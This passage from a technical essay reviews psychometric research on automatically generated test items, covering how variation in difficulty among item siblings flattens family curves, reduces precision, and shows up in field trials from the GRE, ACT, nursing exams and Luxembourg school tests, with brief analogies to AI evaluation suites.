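The success rate rises by 70 percentage points from the weakest to the strongest of these pupils on the sibling of medium difficulty, but by only 54 points on a randomly drawn sibling. Strong pupils sometimes get the hard sibling and weak pupils sometimes get the easy one, so a right answer is weaker evidence that a pupil is strong.

The older model that the constant of 1.7 imitates, called the normal ogive, gives an exact formula for the flattening. In that model, a person's performance on an item varies randomly around θ, with a variance of 1/a², and the person succeeds when it exceeds the item's difficulty. Drawing a random sibling adds a separate source of variation, with a variance of τ². The two variances add up, so the family's curve has the same average difficulty and a lower discrimination:

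a* = 1 / √(1/a² + τ²)

Mislevy and colleagues give this result for an item whose discrimination is known and whose difficulty is uncertain.

The largest difficulty variance that Bejar and colleagues simulated was 0.337, a standard deviation of 0.58. If each item's discrimination, a, is 1, the family's discrimination falls to 1 / √1.337, or about 0.86. A test's precision depends on its information, which is the sum of its items' information. For a person whose ability is near an item's difficulty, the item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so each sibling supplies about 75% of the information it would if its difficulty were known. A test built entirely from such families therefore needs about a third more questions to be equally precise, or 37 to 38 instead of 28. The calculation ignores guessing.

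More generally, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of 1 + a²τ². The extra length is therefore small for items that discriminate weakly and large for those that discriminate sharply:

| Difficulty variance (τ²) | Spread (τ) | Extra questions, a = 0.5 | Extra questions, a = 1 | Extra questions, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 0.15 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.237 | 0.49 | 6% | 24% | 95% |
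| 0.337 | 0.58 | 8% | 34% | 135% |

A highly discriminating item locates a person precisely relative to its difficulty, which helps little if that difficulty is unknown. Without the scaling constant of 1.7, a discrimination of 1 describes a flatter curve, and a variance of 0.337 then requires only about 12% more questions.

Geerlings and colleagues estimated the product of difficulty and discrimination, so the variance among siblings is roughly the fraction of extra questions a test would need. The variance of 0.124 in the children's test would require about 12% more questions, and the inflated estimate of 0.284 would have implied 28% more.

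### What happens to scores in simulated tests

In a real exam nobody knows a candidate's true ability, so nobody can say directly how far a score is off. A simulation gets around this by inventing the candidates. Bejar and colleagues simulated an adaptive test of 28 questions with their 147 GRE item models and the 261 ordinary items left in the pool. For each question, the program went through these steps:

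1. It chose an item model or an ordinary item to suit the current estimate of the candidate's ability.
2. For an item model, it drew the "true" discrimination, difficulty and guessing values of a new sibling from a distribution centered on the parent item's values.
3. It used the true values to compute the candidate's chance of success, and a random draw to decide whether the answer was right.
4. It updated the ability estimate with the family's flattened curve, because the developers of a real test would not know the sibling's true values.

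The program used the same published values for ordinary items throughout. Bejar and colleagues ran the simulation with perfect isomorphs and then with three levels of difficulty variance among siblings, 0.023, 0.237 and 0.337, which they called the best, medium and worst cases. Discrimination and guessing varied too.

They found no bias at any ability level in any of the four conditions, meaning that the estimates were right on average. Differences between siblings did reduce precision. The best case was almost as precise as the test with perfect isomorphs, but the medium and worst cases were less precise, especially in the middle of the score range. Bejar and colleagues found this reassuring because a slightly longer test can make up for lost precision, while bias would be harder to correct.

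They had expected the medium case to fall between the other two, but it came out close to the worst. They suggested that a variance of 0.237 may already do as much damage as one of 0.337. There is a simpler explanation, based on the flattening formula. If half the questions in each test came from item models with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of a score would rise by less than 1% in the best case, by 5% in the medium case and by 7% in the worst. The difference between 5% and 7% would be hard to see on a graph of simulated results.

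*An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* (Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan, 2002) reported a similar result for verbal GRE items, using a simulated test that gives everyone the same questions. It projected that scoring with family information alone, instead of each item's true values, would reduce precision by less than 10%. If precision there means information, the formula gives a 10% loss when discrimination is 1 and the spread is about 0.33.

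Unequal siblings can distort developers' conclusions about the questions even when scores remain accurate. *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2016) simulated several kinds of variation among siblings and analyzed the results with four models. When a model did not account for differences in difficulty, those differences biased its other estimates in specific, predictable ways. Estimates of people's ability were largely unaffected. Lathrop and Cheng add that analysts can use these patterns to identify problematic templates. The flattened curve suggests one such pattern, since siblings may differ in difficulty if their pooled family discriminates much less sharply than its parent did.

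*Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023) simulated adding the effects of incidentals to the model of difficulty, so that a name or number that made a question harder no longer counted as random variation. This improved the estimates of ability, especially when siblings differed a lot in difficulty. For example, if awkward division makes half the lawn problems 0.3 harder than the family average and round numbers make the other half 0.3 easier, these differences alone produce a variance of 0.09. An analyst who knows the cause can include the differences in the prediction, so they don't reduce precision. This only works if the developer has a record of the incidentals in each sibling, which a template provides.

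Geerlings and colleagues used simulation to find the best way to allocate a fixed number of calibration responses. They created 500 or 1,000 test-takers, each of whom answered one item from every family, and gave each family 10 or 20 siblings. With more siblings, fewer people answered each one, so the estimates of individual siblings became less accurate, but those of the families became more precise. With eight families and 1,000 test-takers, going from 10 siblings to 20 reduced the variance of the estimated family difficulty from 0.013 to 0.010.

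This is because the error in a family's average has two parts. One comes from the limited total number of responses, however they are spread over the siblings. The other is roughly τ² divided by the number of siblings, so only more siblings can reduce it. If one sibling happens to be hard, a thousand more answers to it will confirm that it is hard but won't show whether it is typical. Likewise, an AI developer who has 1,000 rollouts to estimate a family's average elicitation rate will usually learn more by running 100 scenarios ten times each than by running ten scenarios 100 times each.

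### Where the finding of no bias could fail

Bejar and colleagues had no data from real siblings when they chose their three variances. They used items that the testing program had calibrated repeatedly to keep its scores on one scale. Each calibration used a new group of candidates and produced a slightly different estimate of the same item's difficulty. The "worst case" variance of 0.337 therefore measures how much estimates for identical questions can vary, and Bejar and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect it if siblings were perfect isomorphs. Real siblings could differ by more or less, and the simulation cannot show which. It also applied one level of variance to all 147 item models at a time, whereas in practice some templates will be much worse than others. Bejar and colleagues later gave real siblings to a few hundred students.

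The absence of bias also depends on scoring the answers with the flattened curves, as the program did. A developer who copies the parent's curve to all the siblings assumes that a right answer is more informative than it is. Suppose everyone takes the same long test of siblings with an average difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a variance of 0.337. A person with an ability of 2 will get as many right as the parent's curve predicts for someone at 1.73, and so will score 1.73. People at the low end will get scores that are too high by the same proportion. Adding questions only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value. The effect should be smaller in an adaptive test, because the computer keeps choosing questions near the person's level.

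Mislevy and colleagues use real data to show the effect of ignoring uncertainty, though the uncertainty in their data came from small calibration samples, not from siblings. They analyzed 19 mathematics questions from a US national survey of pupils, which they had calibrated on only 100 children. Treating the estimated values as exact made the margins of error on the children's abilities about 10% too small. Using averaged curves still made them about 4% too small, because that method ignores the links between errors in different items. They also cite earlier work in which a calibration sample of 400 led to biased ability estimates and margins of error more than 40% too small on average.

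This may explain why Lathrop and Cheng found so little effect on people's scores. When analysts pool responses to all the siblings and fit one curve, the curve comes out flat without any correction, and scores based on it are about right. Developers who follow weak theory and borrow the parent's values have to make the correction themselves.

A further condition is that siblings scatter evenly around the parent. Bejar and colleagues built this into the program by centering every family on its parent's published values. A real template may produce siblings that are mostly easier than the parent, for example because the developer listed rounder numbers than those in the original question. If the siblings in a test are on average 0.2 easier than the curves imply, everybody's score will be about 0.2 too high, and again a longer test will not correct the error.

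Finally, luck has to be independent from one family to the next. A candidate who gets an unusually hard sibling of one template may get an easy sibling of another, and over 28 templates the differences mostly cancel out. With a spread of 0.58, the average difficulty of 28 randomly drawn siblings has a standard deviation of only 0.11. Differences that affect all the templates at once do not cancel out. If a developer revised the instructions for every template and made all the questions wordier and a little harder, even a test with hundreds of questions would be harder than the calibration implied.

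Such a shift can easily occur when a language model writes the items, because replacing the generator with a newer model may change the tone, length and realism of every scenario in a behavioral suite. Suppose the new scenarios are 0.5 easier on average, meaning they elicit the behavior more readily, and have a discrimination of 1 in the formula without the constant. A model that showed the behavior in 50% of rollouts on the old suite will show it in about 62% on the new one. Generating more scenarios with the same generator will make this misleading figure more precise without correcting it.

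## Small trials of generated siblings

Bejar and colleagues' simulation did not show how much real siblings differ. Between 1992 and 2019, teams gave real siblings to test-takers and got very different results. In some families the siblings were nearly interchangeable, while in others a sibling's difficulty could be far from its parent's.

### The GRE field study

In one of these trials, Bejar and colleagues paid 282 college seniors and first-year graduate students who had recently taken the GRE to sit two more tests. The volunteers were unusually good at mathematics, with earlier quantitative scores averaging 718, compared with 565 for everyone who takes the GRE. Their scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 88, compared with 143).

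The first test was adaptive and had 28 questions. The computer generated between 14 and 21 of each person's questions on the spot from the 147 item models and took the rest from the ordinary pool. It scored the answers with the flattened curves for the worst case in the simulation. For the 243 people with usable records, new scores correlated at .87 with old ones. That is as high as the correlation between two attempts at the real GRE, and Bejar and colleagues called the comparison "extremely reassuring".

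The correlation of .87 is reassuring about scores, but it provides almost no information about how equal the siblings are. Siblings as unequal as those in the worst simulated case would have raised standard errors by only about 7%, lowering the correlation to about .86. With 243 people, the margin of error on the correlation is larger than that difference.

The average score fell from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues attribute the drop to regression to the mean and low motivation, since nothing depended on the result. Regression could account for much of it. If the volunteers had been chosen for their high first scores, a correlation of .87 would predict an average of about 698 on the second attempt. But the team did not choose them that way, so regression may explain less of the drop. Rescoring the answers with the parents' original curves did not change the average, which rules out the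 flattening as the cause.

A third explanation is that the siblings were harder than their parents. To lower scores by 25 points, they would have had to be harder by an average of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 on the ability scale. The trial cannot exclude this because nobody answered parents and siblings side by side.

### Correlated difficulties and equal difficulties

The second test allowed a more direct comparison. Bejar and colleagues wrote three fixed forms of 30 questions and assigned people to them at random. The first 20 questions on every form came from the same 20 item models in the same order, so the fifth question on one form was a sibling of the fifth question on the others. They had usable records for 277 people, about 92 per form. (The last ten questions were further siblings from ten of the same models, but the published analysis covers only the first 20.)

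The difficulties of the siblings on any two forms correlated at .80 to .88. Test takers also spent about the same time on siblings, but very different times on items from different families. Bejar and colleagues concluded that they had achieved "a high level of isomorphicity".

The correlations do not establish this, because they measure only whether the families keep their order and relative distances from one form to the next. If every question on the third form had been one unit harder than its sibling on the first, the two sets of difficulties would still have correlated perfectly. A wide range of family difficulties also raises the correlation. The parents' published difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.15. If family averages vary that much and siblings scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the simulation's medium case, two perfectly calibrated forms will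 correlate at 1.15² / (1.15² + 0.5²) = .84.

Comparing siblings one pair at a time takes more people than the trial had. Bejar and colleagues expressed difficulty in logits, where the logit of a success rate p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose that 80% of the 92 people on a form get a question right, which is an assumed figure. The standard error of the logit is then

1 / √(92 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.26

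and the standard error of the difference between two such siblings is 0.37. Their estimated difficulties have to differ by about 0.7 logits before a test at the usual 5% level can tell them apart, which means, for example, success rates of 80% and 67%. A pair whose true difficulties are exactly that far apart would still pass as equal about half the time. A developer who runs each of two AI scenarios 92 times faces the same limit.

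Pooling all 20 families gives a better idea of the typical difference. From the published standard deviations and correlations, one can work out that the difference between two siblings had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the paper's scale. What that means depends on which logarithm the team used, which they do not state:

- With natural logarithms, groups of 92 people would produce differences of about 0.3 by chance alone, so the siblings look as equal as this trial could show.
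- With base-ten logarithms, the figure becomes 0.57 natural logits. Chance explains about 0.4 of that, which leaves a within-family spread of roughly 0.3.

The second reading seems likelier because it implies an average success rate near 80%, while the first implies about 65%, which is low for people this able. A spread of 0.3 logits is about 0.2 on the GRE's difficulty scale, not far above the 0.15 in the simulation's best case. This supports Bejar and colleagues' conclusion fairly well for the average family, and better than their correlations do. Their trial was too small to show whether any particular one of the 20 templates was bad.

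### Sixteen families on the ACT

An earlier trial had more than four times as many people per sibling. *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items* (Meisner, Luecht and Reckase, 1993) reports on 16 item models for the ACT, an American college admissions test. The models covered school mathematics from pre-algebra to intermediate algebra, and the team limited the random numbers so that siblings would need nearly identical skills. Each model produced eight siblings, one for each of eight test forms given in spring 1992, and about 426 students answered each sibling.

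In six of the 16 families, success rates differed by more than chance could explain. Meisner and colleagues used a very strict threshold to allow for testing 16 families at once. At the ordinary 5% level the count would be eight, where chance would produce about one. The six were these:

| Task | Success rates, lowest and highest sibling | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the solutions of x² + x − 12 = 0 | 45%, 59% | Harder when the middle coefficient is 1 than when it is 2, 3 or 4 |
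| Smallest integer greater than √53 | 50%, 62% | Harder when the answer is 9 or 10 |
| New price of a $60 room after a 22% rise | 67%, 81% | None found |
| Slope of a line parallel to 2x + 3y = 3 | 47%, 62% | One hard sibling, the only one with a repeated digit |
| Finding k in (x + k)² = x² + 48x + k² | 48%, 68% | One easy sibling, with the smallest middle coefficient (22) |
| Value of a that gives two equations infinitely many solutions | 27%, 40% | None found |

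The team treated all of these features as incidentals when it wrote the models. Some of the explanations are plausible. For example, a coefficient of 1 isn't written in the equation, which may confuse students who have learned a rule for the sum of the solutions. The explanation for the square roots is weaker, because the sibling whose answer was 11 belonged to the easier group. With only eight siblings per family and many features to choose from, someone looking for a pattern after the fact will usually find one. Meisner and colleagues were already running a second study to check.

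Most of the differences were modest. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, the published success rates have an average within-family spread of about 0.14 logits, or three to four percentage points. The most uneven family, the one with k, has a spread of about 0.24 logits, or six points. These families were also more favorable cases than most, because the team picked topics that suited generation and did not try to represent the whole test.

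The eight sets of 16 questions were more alike than the individual questions were, though one set discriminated somewhat better than the others. Meisner and colleagues recall a similar result from Hively's team in 1968, when total scores on tests made from the same item forms agreed closely but the team had "only moderate faith" in the individual forms as homogeneous categories. A developer who checks only total scores can therefore miss uneven families.

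Meisner and colleagues saw two uses for a family whose unevenness they could explain. They could tighten the template until its siblings were alike, or keep the feature that explained the unevenness and use it as a radical. Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) pursued the second idea in *Items by Design*. They systematically varied the features of two families of GRE word problems to see how the features affected the items' statistics, and whether knowing the features could make up for a smaller field trial. They left open how to manage such variants in a pool of questions and how to put the statistical procedures into practice. Graf, Peterson and colleagues (2005) pursued the first idea in *Psychometric and Cognitive Analysis as a Basis for the Design and Revision*. They described a cycle in which content specialists, statisticians and cognitive scientists revise an item model until the statistics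 of its items become more predictable. Both approaches use data from siblings to find the faults in a template.

### Nursing questions with one part changed

The mathematics trials mostly varied numbers. Wendt, Kao and colleagues (2009), in *Developing Item Variants*, worked with questions from a licensing exam for nurses, where a small change in content can matter more. They started with 72 source questions that had performed well in live exams. They kept the sentence structure, length and grammar but changed the right answer, part of the question text, one wrong option, or several of these. They placed the variants in live exams as unscored questions and analyzed the 341 that at least 400 candidates had answered.

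Wendt and colleagues measured difficulty on the Rasch scale, whose unit is the logit, and subtracted each source question's difficulty from its variant's.

| What changed | Variants | Average change in difficulty | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong option | 101 | −0.01 | 0.63 |
| Question text | 105 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Right answer | 71 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Several parts, or added options | 64 | 0.59 | 1.45 |

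Replacing one wrong option did not change the difficulty on average, but it made some questions easier and others harder. A candidate with a 60% chance on the source question would have about a 74% chance on a variant one standard deviation easier and about a 44% chance on one a standard deviation harder. Calibration error can explain little of this variation, because samples of 400 or more give standard errors of only about 0.1. A wrong option affects difficulty because a candidate who half knows the answer has to choose between it and the right one.

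Wendt and colleagues count 79 of the 341 variants, or 23%, as significantly different from their source, and treat the rest as isomorphs. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that two questions are equivalent. The count is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. Multiple-response questions, in which a candidate may have to mark several right answers, became 1.5 logits harder on average, yet the paper lists only two of 33 as significantly different. Calculation questions changed much less in difficulty but have the highest share of significant changes, 44%.

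With standard errors near 0.1, a difference of about 0.3 should count as significant. If changes in difficulty were normally distributed with the published average of 0.17 and standard deviation of 0.96, about three quarters of the variants would differ from their source by more than that. Most likely, somebody swapped the "yes" and "no" columns, in which case 77% of the variants, not 23%, differed from their source. The swapped figures also fit each type of question, since 94% of the multiple-response questions and 56% of the calculation questions would have changed.

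Even so, about 84% of the variants met the exam's statistical standards, compared with about 60% of new questions written in the usual way. Using variants can therefore save an exam program a good deal of wasted writing if it calibrates every question. If it skipped the field trial and gave each variant its source's difficulty, the difficulty estimates would often be wrong by half a logit or more.

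### Number series with small numbers

A developer working from strong theory might hope to do better by tightly controlling the incidentals. Sun, Liu and Luo (2019), in *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*, built a generator for puzzles in which people continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Their 18 item models combined different types of number (whole numbers, fractions and square roots) with different rules, and some required solvers to find a second pattern in the differences or ratios between neighboring numbers. To keep arithmetic from interfering with reasoning, they kept the starting numbers and steps at 5 or below and accepted answers written as expressions that had not been calculated. They gave 466 students in Beijing 92 puzzles divided among four test booklets, with some puzzles shared as anchor items.

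The radicals predicted difficulty well. Predictions from the linear logistic test model correlated at .97 with the measured difficulties of the 18 families and at .88 with those of the individual puzzles, explaining 77% of the variance among puzzles. One result contradicts the model's assumption that a radical always adds the same amount of difficulty. Sequences with a constant difference were easier than sequences with a constant ratio when they used whole numbers but harder when they used fractions, probably because adding fractions, unlike multiplying them, requires a common denominator. Sun and colleagues had to add separate terms to the model for such combinations.

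Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the siblings were still unequal in difficulty. They do not publish a within-family spread, but their statistics imply that difficulty had a standard deviation of about 1.7 logits across all the puzzles. The unexplained 23% of the variance therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, which includes calibration error. Without that error, the spread within families was probably around 0.7 logits, several times that of the ACT families. Sun and colleagues could not say which incidentals were responsible. They note that Arendasy and co-authors had already argued in 2007 that questions from one item model need not have comparable properties.

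One puzzle shows how a seemingly harmless choice of numbers can change the task. The generator produced the series 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 from an item model meant to require two steps. The solver was supposed to find the differences, 3, 2, 5 and 7, and notice that each difference is the sum of the two before it. But with these starting numbers, each term of the series is also the sum of the two before it, so the puzzle needed only one step. Sun and colleagues found the problem and removed the puzzle. Other starting numbers may have made a pattern only slightly easier to see, and nobody would have noticed those.

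### When one sibling helps with another

Siblings can also affect each other, since a student who has just solved one lawn problem may find the next one easier. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) recount in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* that the Educational Testing Service had adopted policies to limit this risk for the GRE because it assumed test-takers could carry a solution from one variant to another. The worry was that people would memorize a rule such as "if the question involves jelly beans, add the two numbers" and answer correctly without understanding the question.

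Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, tested the assumption on 406 undergraduates who had never taken the GRE. Everybody took a first test and then the same second test of 27 retired GRE questions. For each question in the second test, the first test had contained one of three things:

- a close variant, which needed the same mathematics but had different names, numbers or setting;
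- a matched question, which covered the same area of mathematics at about the same difficulty but was otherwise unrelated;
- a look-alike, which had the same figure or story but needed different mathematics.

Morley and colleagues divided the second test into three sets of nine questions and rotated the three treatments among them. The average numbers correct, adjusted for ability, were as follows.

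| Seen in the first test | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close variant | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Matched question | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Look-alike | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

Having seen a close variant raised scores by a little under half a question out of nine in two of the sets, or about five percentage points per question. It made no significant difference in the third. Having seen a look-alike lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.7 of a question compared with a matched one. Some students read explanations of the questions they had got wrong before the second test, but this had no significant effect. The benefit of a close variant did not depend noticeably on ability, gender, ethnicity or field of study.

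Five percentage points is about 0.2 logits, more than the average spread in the ACT families. If the same people answer several siblings in a field trial, the effect of practice could therefore look like a difference in difficulty, unless the order varies from person to person. Wendt and colleagues put no more than three variants of a source question into one pool of trial questions and controlled which candidates saw them. In Sun and colleagues' trial, each student answered several siblings. With ability accounted for, answers to puzzles from the same model correlated at 0.128, against 0.028 for puzzles from different models. Both figures are below the usual warning level of 0.2, so they considered the dependence negligible. This problem does not arise for AI models that start each rollout afresh.

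The students in Morley and colleagues' study saw each variant once, shortly before the second test, and had little reason to study it. People preparing for a real exam have weeks, and Morley and colleagues expected coaching schools to start teaching the templates. They suggested writing templates in pairs that look alike but need different mathematics, so that memorizing how a question looks would lead people to the wrong method. Coaching schools would then have to teach students to tell the paired questions apart, which largely means teaching them the mathematics.

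## Large-scale data on generated siblings

In the ACT and nursing trials, about 400 people answered each question, which was enough to identify some uneven families. Several teams have since analyzed data from thousands of test-takers in an admissions test, an adaptive mathematics test, university courses and a national school survey. They agree that siblings sometimes differ but disagree on how often.

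### An admissions test and an adaptive mathematics test

A testing program that generates items needs to tell good templates from bad ones. Sinharay and Johnson's *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (2005) proposed several rough diagnostics of how isomorphic a family's items are, and one rigorous statistical test.

A rough check of this kind can be done by hand. Suppose 1,000 people answer each of four siblings, and the success rates are 62%, 64%, 66% and 70%. The variance of these rates is 11.7 squared percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.3, which leaves 9.4, or a within-family standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points (0.14 logits). With only 100 people per sibling, sampling error would produce a variance of about 23, and the same four rates would be no evidence that the siblings differ.

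A more rigorous check is to fit two models to the same answers, one with a single curve for the whole family and the other the item cloning model. If the item cloning model fits clearly better, the siblings are not isomorphs. Sinharay and Johnson (2008) applied a hierarchical model of this type in a case study, *Use of Item Models in a Large-Scale Admissions Test*. In 2005 they had written that the scoring of generated items needed more research.

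The problem is harder when a program writes a new question for every test-taker. Attali (2018), in *Automatic Item Generation Unleashed*, evaluated a low-stakes adaptive mathematics test that did this with many item models. Earlier work on calibrating families instead of individual items had relied on simulations and small-scale illustrations. In such a test, too few people see any one sibling for analysts to estimate its success rate. They can still estimate how much success rates vary among siblings by checking whether two people who got the same sibling get the same result more often than two equally able people who got different siblings.

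This signal is weak. If half of all answers are right and the spread in sibling difficulty is 0.3 logits, the siblings' success rates have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, and the results of two people who share a sibling correlate at only about 0.02. An analyst would need roughly 8,000 such pairs to distinguish that correlation from zero. If no two people get the same sibling, there are no pairs, and unequal difficulty appears only as a flatter family curve.

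Both projects had to allow for siblings that differed in difficulty. Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, cite them as examples of a wider problem with weak theory. Templates often failed to produce consistent items even when the siblings were meant to be equally hard, so analysts had to give each item its own random deviation from the family average. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* similarly concludes, for the field as a whole, that calibrating families can save a lot of money if siblings vary little and a model can describe the variation, but that "this is not always the case".

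### Three hundred generators in university courses

In *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019) analyzed two years of student answers to questions from more than 300 item generators in four university science and engineering courses. In most cases, the values a generator picked did not significantly affect a question's difficulty.

The exceptions were more likely with parameters that take fewer than ten values than with those drawn from a large and often continuous range, such as any length between 2 and 5 meters. Parameters with few values sometimes stood for different versions of the problem, which could change its difficulty. For example, one value might make a force point upward and another downward. Reversing a force may change a sign that students often get wrong, whereas changing a length from 3.1 to 3.2 meters doesn't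 affect the method of solution. The uneven quadratic equations on the ACT, with only four possible middle coefficients, fit this pattern.

Part of the contrast may come from differences in statistical power. If 400 students answer a question with two versions, each version gets about 200 answers, and a difference of nine or ten percentage points will usually show up. If the same students get 400 different beam lengths, an analyst can look for a trend, such as longer beams being harder, but will probably miss an effect that appears only at a few values. This somewhat weakens the finding that continuous parameters are mostly harmless.

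Chen and colleagues also reviewed the uneven generators by hand and found the cause generally easy to understand, but only once they had seen the data. They conclude that teachers can reasonably use generated questions because a program can flag the few bad generators for repair. This is an argument for checking generators after use, which requires somebody to collect the answers.

### 612 picture problems in Luxembourg

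The most detailed recent data come from Luxembourg, where the national school monitoring program tests every pupil in Grades 1, 3 and 5. The pupils speak many languages at home, so the mathematics test relies on pictures and uses little text. Sonnleitner and colleagues built 48 item models for it, with eight on numbers and calculation and eight on geometry in each grade. Cognitive psychologists and teachers trained in test development started from parent items that had performed well in earlier years. For each parent item, they listed the features that should affect difficulty, based on research into how children learn mathematics or, where there was little research, on classroom experience. The researchers call the result a proto-theory because it collects separate findings without claiming to explain the whole skill.

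The team then varied radicals and contexts separately, which the earlier trials had seldom done. In one Grade 1 model, children match objects with numbers and put them in order. Sonnleitner and colleagues expected descending order to be harder than ascending order, since children associate larger objects with larger numbers and have to suppress that habit. They also varied the sequence of the objects and showed the same task with different pictures, which were supposed to be incidentals. For this model the plan worked almost perfectly. Only the direction of the order affected difficulty, and two difficulty values were enough for all 12 items.

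The 48 models produced 612 items. Pupils answered the number items in November 2021 and the geometry items in November 2022. The main tests were taken by 35,058 pupils. About 22,400 of them, chosen at random, also took one of six booklets of generated items for their grade, with 365 to 818 pupils per booklet. The regular test questions served as anchor items for all the booklets.

For each item model, the analysis had up to four steps:

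1. Fit a statistical model in which every item has its own difficulty.
2. Fit a simpler one in which items with the same radicals share a difficulty, and keep it if a likelihood ratio test finds no significant loss of fit. (This test compares how probable the observed answers are under each model.)
3. If the simpler model fails, give separate difficulties to items that have the same radicals but different contexts, and test again.
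4. If that fails too, look for features that nobody had planned, and give any items that still do not fit their own difficulties.

### What the headline percentages measure

Sonnleitner and colleagues write that their models explained 82.29% of the variance in difficulty among the number items and 64.93% among the geometry items, but these figures are average percentages of items that did not need a difficulty of their own, not shares of variance. The team calculated the percentage for each item model and then averaged over the models, so a model with six items has the same weight as one with 48. Pooling the items gives lower figures.

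| | Numbers | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Generated items | 360 | 252 |
| Published average of the models' percentages | 82.29% | 64.93% |
| Items that needed no difficulty of their own | 288 (80%) | 135 (54%) |
| Separate difficulty values in the final models, including outliers | about 165 | 155 |

The last row adds up the counts in the paper's annexes and shows how much calibration the templates would have saved. The 612 items needed about 320 difficulty values, or one for every two items. Some of these values reflect radicals that the team varied on purpose, so the ratio is not a failure rate. But it shows that "explained" items often differed in difficulty. For example, if pictures of apples are easier than pictures of cars and the analysis assigns one difficulty to each group, all the items in both groups count as explained.

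These percentages differ from a true share of variance, like the 80% that Embretson reported for matrix problems, because they depend on sample size. With a large enough sample, an analyst could detect tiny differences among 12 siblings and give each its own difficulty, even if the radicals accounted for nearly all the variance, while with a small sample none of the 12 would need its own value, however poor the theory. The fourth step also raises the percentages, because the analysts set aside the items that did not fit and then counted the rest as explained. Sonnleitner and colleagues argue that they did not overfit, since nearly all the features came from the original design, but they call a confirmatory study with newly generated items the essential next step.

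Much of the trouble in geometry came from three item models, one in each grade, that all tested recognizing and comparing shapes. None of their 78 items could share a difficulty value with another, and they make up two thirds of the 117 geometry items that needed their own value. Without them, the pooled figure for geometry would be 78%, close to the figure for numbers. The skill may be hard to model, or the problem may be the task of picking out one shape among several. One Grade 3 number model failed in the same way, but the paper identifies different models in its text and its annex.

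For the number items, the strongest radicals were those that research on children's arithmetic would suggest, such as larger numbers, carrying, borrowing and reversed order. The analysis also found two unplanned radicals. In Grade 1, difficulty depended on whether the objects to be compared lay side by side or one above the other, and on whether the answer to a subtraction was odd or even. Some radicals no longer affected difficulty for older pupils. Carrying mattered in Grade 3 but not in Grade 5, probably because older pupils have practiced it so much. A feature is therefore a radical only for a certain group of test-takers, and a list made for one group may be wrong for another.

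### When the picture changes the difficulty

The pictures often affected item difficulty, which incidentals should not do. The table shows how many item models had at least one context that significantly changed the difficulty.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Geometry | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

(The eighth Grade 1 number model is missing because, through an error in the booklets, pupils saw it only without a context. For the other seven, the paper's text gives six, but its list of significant effects names only five.)

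In most affected number models, one picture made the problem easier or harder. In three of them, abstract versions differed in difficulty from versions set in everyday life, and in one Grade 1 model, a picture based on gender stereotypes affected difficulty. The team found no rule for which contexts item writers should avoid, although experts had chosen the pictures from familiar classroom materials and screened them for bias.

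Sonnleitner and colleagues interpret the drop in Grade 5 as a sign that older children pay less attention to the surface of a problem. Smaller samples cannot explain the drop, since more pupils took each booklet in Grade 5 than in Grade 1. But the Grade 5 models had fewer items each (an average of 11 for numbers, compared with about 20 in Grade 1), so there were fewer chances to find an odd context.

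The effects may have been small. For example, if a Grade 1 model has 12 items, six in each of two contexts, and about 450 pupils answer each item with 60% succeeding, each context gets about 2,700 answers. A difference of 0.11 logits, or less than three percentage points, is then significant at the 5% level. Two individual siblings would have to differ by about six points. The design was therefore much better at detecting a context that shifts several items than a single unusual item. Sonnleitner and colleagues do not report the spread within families, and they write that they had too few items per model to separate it from the variation between families.

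### Questions that are harder for some groups

Siblings can also be equally hard on average and still be unequal for particular groups of people. Testers call this differential item functioning: people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of success on an item. A gap between the groups' average scores is not enough to show it, because the groups may differ in ability. In the Rasch model, differential item functioning adds a term to the formula:

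logit(P) = θ − b − δG

Here G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and δ (delta) is the item's extra difficulty for that group. Suppose Ann's lawn problem has a difficulty of 0, and δ is 0.5 for pupils who have never seen a garden priced by the square meter. A pupil of average ability outside that group then has a 50% chance of solving it, and an equally able pupil in the group has a 38% chance.

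Testers usually check for this item by item, after people have answered. With a template, they can check each component instead. Sonnleitner and colleagues call this approach differential radical functioning. For a single feature, the model is

logit(P) = θ − (β_0 + qβ) − G(m + qγ)

where q is 1 if the item has the feature, β is the difficulty it adds for everyone, m is the general gap between the groups and γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that the feature adds for one group only. If γ is not zero, every sibling with the feature is likely to be harder or easier for that group, including siblings that the program has yet to generate.

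In one Grade 1 model, for instance, children add dots to mushrooms until they reach a given total. Girls found the task easier than boys did when the total was 10, but there was no such difference when it was 5. Sonnleitner and colleagues suggest that girls rely more on counting, which is slow but reliable, while boys more often try to recall the answer.

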